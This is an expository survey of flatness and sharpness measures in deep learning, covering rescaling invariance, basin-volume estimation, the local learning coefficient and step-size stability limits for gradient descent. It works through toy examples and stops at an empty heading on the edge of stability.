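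Training on cross-entropy tends to keep raising a network's confidence long after it classifies every training example correctly. A network that trains longer can therefore look flatter without classifying anything differently. Taleghani and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this link between confidence and flatness "confidence-flatness coupling". It affects even measures that are invariant to rescaling, because higher confidence changes the network's output probabilities and hence the function it computes. Comparing networks at equal training loss would remove some of the effect.

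### Scaling the perturbation to the weights

The most common repair makes perturbations proportional to the weights they act on. Li and colleagues used filter normalisation in 2018 to plot loss landscapes. They drew a random direction d and rescaled the part d_f belonging to each convolutional filter f to the filter's own length:

d_f ← ‖f‖ · d_f / ‖d_f‖

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turned the same idea into a general measure, adaptive sharpness:

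max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here T is a diagonal matrix that depends on w. In the element-wise version its entries are |wᵢ|, so the limit applies to each weight's relative change. The measure is invariant because a rescaling that multiplies wᵢ by some factor also multiplies T's i-th entry by that factor, so the set of allowed perturbations stretches along with the loss landscape.

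In the two-weight network, the perturbed weights are a(1 + s) and b(1 + t) with s² + t² ≤ ρ². Since ab = 1 at a minimum, the perturbed loss is ½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)², which does not depend on a or b. With ρ = 0.1, the largest perturbed loss is 0.0107 at every minimum.

This works only for the exact formula. To keep the calculation stable, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant c to every |wᵢ|, which brings the original problem back at extreme scales. With c = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the perturbations allowed at (0.001, 1000) can push the first weight to zero, where the loss is ½. Kwon and colleagues call Keskar's measure a special case of theirs. Its box amounts to c = 1, and this added 1 is why the measure still gave (4, ¼) 2.4 times the sharpness of (1, 1). Biases need separate treatment because ReLU networks also depend on shifts in the biases, which scaling doesn't remove.

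The filter-wise version does not cancel the rescaling of a single ReLU unit, although Kwon and colleagues state that it does. It works when every unit in a layer scales by the same factor, or when batch normalisation absorbs each filter's scale. But suppose a filter in the next layer has weights 3 and 4 on two hidden units, so its length is 5. If the first unit's incoming weights double, the 3 must become 1.5 to keep the network's output the same. For invariance, the perturbation limit on that weight should halve and the limit on the other should stay the same. Instead, the filter's length falls to 4.27, so both limits shrink by 15%. Element-wise scaling handles this case, but it fails when a symmetry mixes units, as in deep linear networks and attention.

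Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed normalised flat minima in 2020. According to Kwon and colleagues, this measure normalises by node, assigning scales to units rather than to single weights. One can write the allowed size of a perturbation to the weight from unit j to unit i as rᵢcⱼ. If both sets of scales follow the weights when a single unit is rescaled, the measure does not change. Kwon and colleagues object that the method requires the weights to be at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and training rarely stops exactly there. The node-wise form also does not correct for mixing symmetries or confidence.

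### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived a measure from robustness to changes in a network's features, meaning the values φ(x) that enter one chosen layer. Let W be that layer's weight matrix. If a matrix A perturbs the features, then

W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ

so the perturbation has the same effect as moving the weights by WA, a change proportional to W. Averaging over such perturbations leads to the measure

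κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · trace(H_st), summed over all pairs of units s and t in the layer

where w_s is the vector of weights into unit s and H_st is the block of the Hessian for w_s and w_t. In the two-weight network, either layer gives κ = a²b² = 1 at every minimum.

Petzka and colleagues describe the measure as invariant to rescaling both whole layers and single neurons. It is invariant when the rescaled neurons belong to the chosen layer. But scaling the units that feed the layer by different factors can change it. In a two-class softmax layer, Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives a formula equivalent to

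κ = p(1 − p) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² · ‖h‖²

where h holds the features. Let there be two features, both equal to 1, with w₁ − w₂ = (1, 1), so that κ is 4p(1 − p). Now double the first hidden unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. The features become (2, 1) and the weight difference (½, 1), which gives 6.25p(1 − p) for the same function. As the scaling factor grows, so does κ, without limit.

The formula also still contains the factor p(1 − p), so doubling the weights of a confident classifier cuts κ to about 4% of its original value. The theory behind the measure requires that the network be at a local minimum and that labels stay constant under small changes to the features. Petzka and colleagues consider the label condition reasonable for image classification.

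In practice, researchers have replaced κ in the last layer with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

κ ≤ ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared weights and p is now the vector of class probabilities. Opazo shows that this proxy is not a function of the network's predictions. Adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same number to every logit, which softmax ignores. With one feature and class weights 1 and −1, ‖W‖² is 2. Adding 10 to both weights raises it to 202, although every probability and κ itself stay the same. Opazo's repair subtracts the average weight vector from every row of W first, which gives the lowest value the proxy can take under such shifts.

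The defect affects training when the proxy is part of the training objective, as it was in a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues on whether flatness matters for generalisation. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks, from small transformers to ResNets, whose predictions were practically identical but whose proxy values differed by a factor of 100. After a single update, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. With the centred version of the proxy, their predictions still matched to near machine precision.

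Opazo acknowledges that these shifts were artificial. In five ResNets trained normally, the raw proxy started only 10% to 12% above the centred one and then moved closer to it. The raw proxy is more likely to mislead when training deliberately raises it, because each step then enlarges the irrelevant common part of the weights. On this evidence, the raw proxy is acceptable for describing ordinary networks, but not for experiments that test causal claims by pushing networks away from flatness.

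Another of Opazo's experiments shows that Dinh's objection applies during training. In five pairs of runs on modular addition, the reported proxy differed about a hundredfold between the two runs in each pair, yet both began to generalise at the same time. Row-centring removes only this one symmetry, and on modular addition the centred bound was still more than 100 times larger than κ.

### Measuring curvature relative to the Fisher matrix

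A more ambitious repair divides the Hessian by the Fisher matrix F, which records how strongly each change of weights alters the predicted probabilities. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define

S = trace(F⁻¹H)

Under a smooth change of coordinates, F and H at a minimum pick up the same Jacobian factors, which cancel in the trace. The measure would therefore be invariant to far more than rescaling, but it is defined only if F has an inverse. F has no inverse when the network has the function-preserving symmetry that motivates the measure, because moving along that symmetry changes no prediction and F is therefore zero in that direction.

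If we leave out the directions where F is zero, S is just the number of remaining directions whenever the remainder term in the Hessian vanishes, because F then equals H. In the two-weight network, with a unit-variance Gaussian model for the target, S equals 1 at every minimum, so it is invariant but can't distinguish one minimum from another. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another invariant measure, warns that invariance alone doesn't guarantee a strong correlation with generalisation.

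The larger claims made by Ahmed and colleagues don't hold up either:

- **Assumptions.** Their theorem on SGD requires F to be positive definite and the training loss to be zero at every minimum. With cross-entropy, zero loss would need probabilities of exactly 1, where F is zero.
- **Preference for low S.** They conclude that SGD favours minima with small S, but the paper concedes that in its derivation the probability of a basin "depends only on H*", the ordinary Hessian. The Fisher determinant enters through an algebraic rewriting. The stated stationary distribution also fails their own balance condition unless F is twice the identity matrix.
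- **Generalisation bound.** S appears in the denominator, so a larger S gives a smaller bound, although the text says the bound increases with S.

Their experiments use only the diagonals of F and H, with a damping constant added to the Fisher entries. Ahmed and colleagues admit that this estimate isn't exactly invariant and attribute this to re-estimating F after rescaling. That can't be the main reason when the rescaling is layer-wise, because corresponding diagonal entries of F and H are then multiplied by the same factor. The factor would cancel, but damping prevents this. Across batch sizes, their estimate for SGD was always about 430 to 500 times the ordinary trace, while the trace varied by a factor of about 2,000. The estimate was thus nearly proportional to the ordinary trace, so these runs can't show an advantage for the invariant measure.

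### Removing symmetries before comparing

One can treat all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point instead of correcting the measure. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) does this for permutations and for the rescaling of single hidden units. In the two-weight network, the product u = ab describes each point, the loss is ½(u − 1)², and the curvature at the minimum is 1. One can also compare only the flattest rescaled copy of each network.

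Both methods correctly give one value for (1, 1) and (4, ¼), but they can disagree about networks that compute different functions. The earlier model with two inputs and solutions u + v = 1 shows this if each coefficient is itself a product, u = a₁b₁ and v = a₂b₂. The training example stays the same. All three measures below are invariant to rescaling:

| Measure | u = ½, v = ½ | u = 1, v = 0 | u = 2, v = −1 |
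|---|---|---|---|
| Trace at the flattest rescaled copy, 2(\|u\| + \|v\|) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Trace with each curvature multiplied by its squared weight, 2(u² + v²) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Trace in the coordinates u and v | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So removing the rescaling symmetry leaves open how to measure distance between the functions that remain, and that choice determines how minima rank by flatness.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* points out that there are other symmetries to remove besides rescaling. If both hidden units receive the same input, only the sum u + v affects the output. All three columns then compute the same function, but the first two measures still differ between them. Surplus units create this freedom in ReLU networks too.

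### Why the ordinary Hessian still governs training

The main reply to Dinh's objection is that training depends on the actual weights. Di Carlo and colleagues accept that the Hessian may be a poor tool for studying generalisation, but point out that, unlike any invariant measure, it still governs the dynamics of SGD.

The networks at (1, 1.04) and (4, 0.26) compute the same function, and their output is 0.04 too high. After one step of gradient descent with η = 0.5, the first has an error of about −0.001 and the second an error of −0.28. Moving them in the same way would require rescaling the step for each weight, which plain SGD doesn't do.

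The objection therefore doesn't apply to claims about where training can settle, or which way noise pushes it, when they refer to the ordinary Hessian. Nor does it apply to claims about how well the stored weights tolerate errors, provided the measure matches the type of error. Ordinary sharpness is appropriate for rounding to a fixed grid, which produces errors of similar size in every weight. But rounding to a fixed number of significant digits produces errors proportional to each weight, so element-wise adaptive sharpness suits it better.

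The rescaling objection shows that raw sharpness can't explain in general why one function generalises better than another. Appealing to SGD's dynamics doesn't solve this, because if SGD tends to reach minima with low ordinary curvature, it may simply be finding better-balanced weights for the same function. Raw sharpness also isn't a fair way to compare networks whose layers differ in scale or normalisation.

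Raw sharpness can still correlate with test error among networks trained in the same way, because Dinh's construction shows that extreme copies exist but not that training reaches them. If the layers stay nearly balanced, the raw trace is close to the lowest value among rescaled copies, which rescaling doesn't change. At (1.2, 0.83), for instance, the trace is about 2.13, only 7% above the lowest value. We have to measure whether real networks stay that balanced, because adjacent layers can drift to very different scales while the function stays the same, according to *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026).

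## Measuring the volume of a basin

Curvature and perturbed loss measure how steeply the loss rises around a minimum, whereas volume measures how much of weight space has low loss. If training resembles a random search, volume is more relevant, because a random point's chance of landing in a region is proportional to the region's volume.

Small differences in width become large differences in volume when there are many dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that a basin twice as wide in each of n directions has 2ⁿ times the volume. With a million weights, a basin only 1% wider in every direction has about 10^4321 times the volume. Researchers therefore report the logarithm of the volume. Errors of hundreds of orders of magnitude in the volume are common.

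### The ellipsoid formula

At a minimum, a move of length t along the i-th principal direction raises the loss by about ½λᵢt². If we allow the loss to rise by c, we reach the threshold at a distance Rᵢ = √(2c/λᵢ). The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with these radii, and its volume is

V = ωₙ · R₁R₂…Rₙ = ωₙ(2c)^(n/2) / √det H

where ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. *Hessian and Basin volume*, an introductory blog post, derives this formula, which gives an infinite volume if even one eigenvalue is zero, as is usual in neural networks.

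A minimum with zero curvature can still have a finite basin. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, but it stays below c only for |w| < c^(1/4). In other cases the basin is infinite, as in the two-weight network.

A commenter on the post proposed leaving out the zero eigenvalues and multiplying the rest. The reply was that the basin is infinitely long in those directions. Leaving out a zero eigenvalue amounts to replacing an infinite length with a length of 1 in whatever units the weights have. If two basins have different numbers of zero eigenvalues, the choice of units can then determine which one looks larger.

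### Why basins can have infinite volume

With a threshold of 0.005, the basin in the two-weight network is the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given a, the strip has height 0.2/a, so its area between a and 2a is 0.2 · ln 2, or about 0.139. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but each doubling of a adds the same area, so the total area is infinite.

Dinh and colleagues proved the same for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, at any minimum where neither layer is entirely zero. Their proof uses the rescaling by α from their argument about sharpness. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, this rescaling multiplies volumes by its Jacobian determinant, α^(n₁ − n₂).

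If n₁ = n₂, rescaling preserves volume. A large enough α moves a small box around the minimum, inside the basin, to a separate box of equal volume. Repeating the move gives infinitely many such boxes, none of them overlapping. They all lie in the same connected low-loss region, so its volume is infinite. If n₁ and n₂ differ, the volume of a single rescaled box grows without limit as α goes to infinity or to zero. Every such minimum therefore has a basin of infinite volume, so total volume can't be used to rank them.

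Measuring only a local region makes the volume finite in the two-weight network, but the volume still depends on the scale of the weights. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, 10 outputs and no biases has 78,400 weights in the first layer and 1,000 in the second. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 1.01 and dividing the second layer's by 1.01 leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the volume of any region by 1.01^77,400, or about 10^334.

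### Sampling random directions

Huang and colleagues estimated basin volume without the Hessian, using a Monte Carlo method:

1. Draw a random direction in weight space, with all directions equally likely.
2. Move from the minimum in that direction until the loss reaches the threshold, and record the distance r.
3. Raise r to the n-th power.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the results, and multiply by ωₙ.

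The n-th power appears because a narrow cone of length r has a volume proportional to rⁿ. Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* used 500 directions with 100 loss evaluations along each, so measuring one volume took 50,000 passes over the dataset.

The method counts only points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without crossing the threshold. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, identify this region as a star domain, a set that contains the line segment from a central point to every other point in the set. The valley in the two-weight network bends, so straight lines soon leave it. At a threshold of 0.005, the region reachable from (1, 1) has an area of only about 0.24, although the basin is infinite.

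*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* calculates this area exactly and finds that it is the same for every minimum on the curve, but leaves open whether this holds for larger networks. In those networks, layer-wise rescaling is linear, so it maps straight lines to straight lines and one minimum's star domain exactly onto the other's. The volume therefore changes by a factor of α^(n₁ − n₂), so it stays the same only when the two layers have the same number of weights.

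### Why typical samples are too small

The average in step 4 is correct over infinitely many directions, but almost every individual sample is too small. For an ellipsoid, the distance r to the boundary in a unit direction u satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + u₂²/R₂² + … + uₙ²/Rₙ²

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction has a small component along every axis, with each uᵢ² averaging 1/n. The sum of the terms uᵢ²/Rᵢ² is therefore close to the mean of 1/Rᵢ², which makes r² close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii. But the true volume depends on the product of the radii, and therefore on their geometric mean, which is larger unless all the radii are equal.

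Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, with half the squared radii equal to 1 and half equal to 100. The harmonic mean is 2/(1 + 0.01), about 1.98, and the geometric mean is 10. A typical sample is then too small by a factor of

(10/1.98)^500 ≈ 10^352

More samples barely help, because the average over all directions is correct only due to extremely rare ones that point almost entirely along the long axes. In this example the logarithm of a single sample has a standard deviation of about 9.5 orders of magnitude, so the best of 3,000 samples would still be more than 300 orders too small. Scherlis and Belrose's printed variance formula has an extra factor of n, which would put this standard deviation at about 300 orders.

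The bias can also make the larger of two basins appear smaller. Suppose a second basin has all 1,000 squared radii equal to 2.5. Every sample gives its exact volume, which is about 50 orders of magnitude larger than a typical estimate for the first basin. But the first basin is actually larger by a factor of 4^500, or about 10^301.

*Hessian and Basin volume* objects that in practice the method tracks the Hessian's trace, not its determinant. The radii satisfy Rᵢ² = 2c/λᵢ, so the harmonic mean of their squares is 2cn/trace, and a typical sample depends only on the trace. The measured volume therefore adds little to average-case sharpness.

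When the estimate is far off, it is almost always too low. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds the true volume by at least m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. When samples differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, the estimate is therefore in effect a lower bound, and the larger of two estimates of the same volume is almost certainly more accurate.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* acknowledges that its estimated volumes grow as more random directions are sampled, and that a small basin could look large if one of those directions followed a rare flat axis. Its rankings were much the same with 50 directions as with 500, which rules out sampling noise as their main cause. The bias toward the trace could still be the main cause, because it affects both sample sizes.

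### Better directions, a finite measure and a different neighbourhood

Scherlis and Belrose changed the method in three ways. The first, preconditioning, makes it sample flat directions more often. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, which has determinant 1 and stretches the flat axes while shrinking the steep ones. They then measure r in the direction of v = Pu and average (r/|v|)ⁿ instead of rⁿ. Dividing by |v| corrects for the uneven sampling, so the average over infinitely many directions stays the same.

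The best P for an ellipsoid is proportional to H^(−1/2). In the 1,000-dimensional example, it multiplies the short axes by 0.316 and the long ones by 3.16. Then r/|v| equals √10 in every direction, so a single sample gives the exact volume.

Large networks require a preconditioner P that takes less computation. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and Scherlis and Belrose used these averages to estimate the diagonal of the Hessian. On a network with 4,810 weights, the estimate worked about as well as the exact diagonal. Surprisingly, the full Hessian gave hardly any improvement over no preconditioning. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the flattest directions at the minimum may not align with the longest directions of the neighbourhood, but they don't know why restricting P to the diagonal helps so much.

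The second change deals with infinite volume. In Scherlis and Belrose's experiments on images of handwritten digits, some pixels were never used in the validation images, so the weights on those pixels could change without effect. They measure the region's probability under the Gaussian distribution that generates the network's starting weights, instead of its ordinary volume. A completely flat direction then contributes a factor of at most 1. If both weights in the two-weight network start from a standard Gaussian, the infinite strip around ab = 1 with positive weights has a probability of about 1.3%.

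But a Gaussian measure depends on scale too, even when the layers are the same size. The density at (4, ¼) is about a thousandth of the density at (1, 1), so the neighbourhood of (4, ¼) has a smaller measure, although both minima compute the same function.

*Hessian and Basin volume* recommends a related correction: adding a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian before taking the determinant. The constant is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) plus k/σ², where k is a number of order 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The Lanczos algorithm can estimate the corrected determinant without computing the full Hessian. This method includes the small eigenvalues that sampling random directions misses, but still assumes a quadratic loss.

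Scherlis and Belrose define most of their neighbourhoods by the network's behaviour instead of its loss. Each neighbourhood is the largest star domain around the trained weights in which the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original outputs and the network's outputs stays within a set limit, usually 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. This definition needs no labels, and the divergence is zero at the trained weights even if training hasn't reached a minimum.

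In the earlier model with inputs weighted by u and v, the training example fixes only u + v, so the low-loss region is an endless strip. If we also require similar outputs on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both u and v must stay near their original values, and the region becomes finite. The result depends on which inputs are compared, and Scherlis and Belrose used held-out data. The volume of a behavioural neighbourhood therefore measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep one particular function, while a basin can contain many functions that agree only on the training set.

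### The estimate for a language model

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained model from its starting distribution at about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸)

They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

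The negative logarithm of the volume can also be read as a description length, the number of bits needed to locate the neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M this is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits of a standard stored number, so it can't be the shortest description of the network. The number of bits is too high because the volume estimate is a lower bound. The Gaussian also increases it by giving little probability to weights far from zero. A weight five standard deviations out adds about 18 bits for that reason alone.

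Local volume also shrank during training, as Scherlis and Belrose had predicted from the idea that a network needs a longer description as it learns more. For Pythia, it dropped rapidly early on, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. The preconditioned and plain estimates fell in parallel. Some of this decline could come from weight growth, since larger weights have lower probability under the starting Gaussian even if the neighbourhood keeps its width.

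Preconditioning raised the Pythia estimate by several times the spread of most plain samples, which suggests that drawing more plain samples would not have closed the gap. The size of the remaining underestimate is unknown. Scherlis and Belrose write that it is "still unclear how close our estimates are to the ground truth". They conclude only that the estimates correlate with the true volume, because the volume falls during training and is smaller for overfitted networks.

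### The local learning coefficient

Another approach asks how fast the volume shrinks as the threshold falls. Let V(c) be the volume near a minimum where the loss is less than c above its lowest value. For small c,

V(c) ~ c^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, not an eigenvalue. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues defined the local version in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) and gave a way to estimate it for large networks.

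The low-loss interval has width 2c^(1/2) for the loss w², so λ = ½, and width 2c^(1/4) for w⁴, so λ = ¼. As c falls from 0.0001 to 10⁻⁸, the width shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002 for w² and from 0.2 to 0.02 for w⁴, so the quartic basin goes from 10 to 100 times as wide as the quadratic one. A comment under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* extends this to w^(2k), for which λ = 1/(2k). The Hessian at the minimum is zero for every k above 1, so it doesn't distinguish those cases. λ is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

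If all n directions are quadratic, each contributes ½ and λ = n/2. A completely flat direction contributes nothing. Each minimum of the two-weight network therefore has λ = ½, whatever its sharpness. Lau and colleagues prove that λ doesn't change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so Dinh's objection doesn't apply to it. However, λ leaves out the constant in front of c^λ, which contains the curvature.

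Where flat directions cross, the full law gains a logarithmic factor:

V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ × (log 1/c)^(m − 1)

The whole number m is the multiplicity. In the two-weight network with target 0, λ is ½ everywhere on the two zero-loss axes. The multiplicity is 2 at the origin, where the axes cross, and 1 elsewhere on them.

In some networks, λ is half the number of weights left after subtracting the dimensions of the symmetry group, the set of weight changes that leave the network's output unchanged. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) considers a linear map from d inputs to d outputs that passes through r hidden units. It has 2dr weights, but λ = ½r(2d − r). With d = 100 and r = 10, λ is 950 instead of 1,000, because inserting any invertible 10 × 10 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged.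 Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that the same rule holds at certain points in networks with polynomial activations. Exact values are rare, and for three-layer networks with more general smooth activations, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound.

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights near the minimum w* with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where t = N/log N and N is the number of training examples. If V(c) ~ c^λ, the density of weights at excess loss c is proportional to c^(λ − 1). Multiplying by e^(−tc) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/t. It follows that

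λ ≈ t × (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each minibatch step. An extra term pulls the weights back toward w*.

The estimates of λ matched the known values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy. The true λ is unknown for the ResNet-18, so its estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar runs.

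There is also no proof that the sampler works in such landscapes. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing guarantees apply only when there is a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, a condition that linear networks with more than one layer already break. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks and found that the most accurate was a version of Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size for each weight.

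### Do flat directions or curved ones dominate?

Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that degeneracy determines local volume in deep learning, while curvature determines it only in classical models. The argument follows from taking logarithms:

−log V(c) ≈ λ log(1/c) − (m − 1) log log(1/c) + constant

As c goes to zero, the first term grows without limit, while the curvature affects only the constant. A basin with lower λ is therefore larger once c is small enough, however sharp its curved directions are.

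Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, apply this to description length. They prove that when the model can represent the true distribution, there is a code for N examples whose excess length is λ log N plus smaller terms. They also found that Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights were generally harder to compress when their estimated λ was larger. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports λ as a measure of complexity, although the true λ of these models is unknown.

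The argument about volume holds only for small enough c, and c may have to be very small. For example, the very shallow quadratic basin 0.0001w² has a higher λ than w⁴, but at c = 0.01 it extends to 10 on either side of the minimum, against about 0.32 for the quartic. The quartic basin is wider only when c is below 10⁻⁸. Scherlis and Belrose want to compare neighbourhoods at a finite size, so they measure V(c) itself over a range of thresholds.

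Scherlis and Belrose's results seem to contradict the claim that flat directions dominate. For Pythia, the logarithm of the estimated volume rose with the logarithm of the KL threshold at a slope close to n/2, the slope expected if every direction were quadratic. An image classifier with 3.4 million weights gave a similar slope for thresholds between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Estimates of λ in other work are always below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than training loss, or that the Gaussian measure may cut the flat directions off.

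The second explanation is doubtful, because a flat direction cut off by a Gaussian contributes the same factor at every threshold and so adds nothing to the slope. A simpler explanation is the estimator itself. Almost any random direction has some component along a curved axis, and for small enough c that component determines where the line crosses the threshold. Each distance r is then proportional to √c, so r^n is proportional to c^(n/2) however many directions are flat. Only the very rare directions that the samples miss could lower the slope. Preconditioning doesn't change this unless it removes the curved component completely.

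The two-weight network has three different exponents for this reason. The true local area shrinks as c^(1/2). The star domain shrinks as c^(3/4), because a straight line leaves the curved valley sooner as the valley narrows. An estimate from any fixed set of random directions shrinks as c¹, an exponent of n/2. A measured slope near n/2 is therefore weak evidence that flat directions are unimportant.

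Scherlis and Belrose propose thermodynamic integration as a check that avoids random lines. Langevin dynamics samples weights with probability proportional to the starting Gaussian times e^(−sC), where C is the KL divergence. Integrating the average of C from s = 0 to s = t gives −log of the Gaussian average of e^(−tC), a smoothed version of the neighbourhood's volume. This would be much slower, and its accuracy would depend on the same samplers that lack guarantees for estimating λ.

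## How step size limits the sharpness of reachable minima

Raw sharpness predicts generalisation poorly, but it determines where gradient descent with a given step size can settle. In this section, sharpness means the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λmax.

### The limit for full-batch descent

Near a minimum, the loss along a principal direction with curvature λ is about ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum. The slope is λx, so one step of full-batch gradient descent gives

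x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

After t steps of size η, the displacement from the minimum along a principal direction with curvature λ is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Each principal direction evolves separately, so one curvature above the limit prevents convergence. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and descent converges. With η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2 and the error in the steep direction grows by 20% per step.

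In the two-weight network, η = 0.2 gives a limit of 10, so descent can settle only where a² + b² is at most 10. On the positive branch, a must therefore lie between about 0.32 and 3.15, which excludes (4, ¼). A run that starts exactly at (4, ¼) stays there because the gradient is zero, but each step multiplies any small error by about −2.2.

On a true quadratic, the error would grow forever. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, stress that unstable steps can still lead to convergence on other losses. The two-weight network is an example. Starting from (4, 0.26) with η = 0.2, the error ab − 1 takes the values

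0.04, −0.09, 0.20, −0.43, 0.95, −2.07, 4.11, −5.77, −0.14

and the run then settles near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is only 2.4. This happens because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Small errors barely change the balance between the weights, but the two largest errors here each cut the difference a² − b² to about a third of its size. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, credit Lewkowycz and colleagues with observing such "catapults" in networks that start with sharpness above 2/η.

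### The stricter limit for minibatches

Minibatches add a second source of instability because curvature varies between them. Suppose that in the two-weight network, one training example in five has input and target √5, and the rest have input and target 0. The average loss is still ½(ab − 1)², and every example fits exactly when ab = 1, so the noise vanishes at the minima. But the curvature across the valley is 5(a² + b²) for one example in five and 0 for the rest. Where a² + b² = 10, these curvatures are 50 and 0, with mean h = 10 and variance s² = 400.

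Let h_B be the average curvature in a minibatch of B independently drawn examples. One step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh_B. Since h_B has mean h and variance s²/B, the average squared error is multiplied by

(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B

Mean-square stability requires this number to be at most 1. With η = 0.1, the first term is zero at these minima and the second is 4/B. Full-batch descent is stable, but with single examples the average squared error quadruples at every step. Descent is unstable with any batch smaller than 4.

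Rearranging the condition shows how noise uses up part of the limit:

h + s²/(hB) ≤ 2/η

In this dataset s² = 4h², so a² + b² can be at most (2/η)/(1 + 4/B). For η = 0.2 this gives:

| Batch | Largest a² + b² allowed | Range of a on the positive branch |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 10 | 0.32 to 3.15 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.36 to 2.81 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.46 to 2.19 |
| 1 | 2 | only a = 1 |

Wu, Ma and E introduced this kind of analysis in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018). Ma and Ying point out in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) that it describes a linearised version of SGD near the minimum, not the original trajectory. But SGD itself can't converge to a minimum where the linearised version is unstable.

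With many weights, x becomes a vector and we have to track the matrix Σ of average products of its entries. If every example fits exactly, each step changes it to

Σ ← average of (I − ηH_B) Σ (I − ηH_B)

where I is the identity matrix and H_B is the minibatch Hessian. SGD is stable if no eigenvalue of this map exceeds 1 in size. But for n weights the map acts on n² numbers, so computing it for a real network is impractical.

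Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the first explicit necessary and sufficient condition for mean-square stability. They proved that reducing the batch size can never raise the largest stable step size. They also showed that SGD has the same threshold as a process that takes a single-example step with probability about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise. This is easy to check in one dimension, where a single-example step adds η²s² to the average squared factor, so taking one with probability 1/B adds η²s²/B.

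Mulayoff and Michaeli infer that even moderate batches have nearly the same stability threshold as full-batch descent. Whether that's true depends on how similar the examples are. Suppose each of N examples curves the loss only in its own direction, perpendicular to the others. If minibatches of B examples contain no repeats, the largest stable step size is only B/N times the full-batch limit. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, build their analysis around a measure of this similarity, which they call coherence.

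Mean-square stability is also stricter than a typical run needs. In the example with η = 0.1 and a² + b² = 10, batches of 3 make the average squared error grow by a third per step. Yet the average logarithm of |1 − ηh_B| is about −0.063, so in a typical run the error shrinks by about 6% per step. The average squared error grows only because a few runs draw several steep examples in quick succession. The weaker condition, that the average logarithm of the error doesn't grow, is called Lyapunov stability.

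### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

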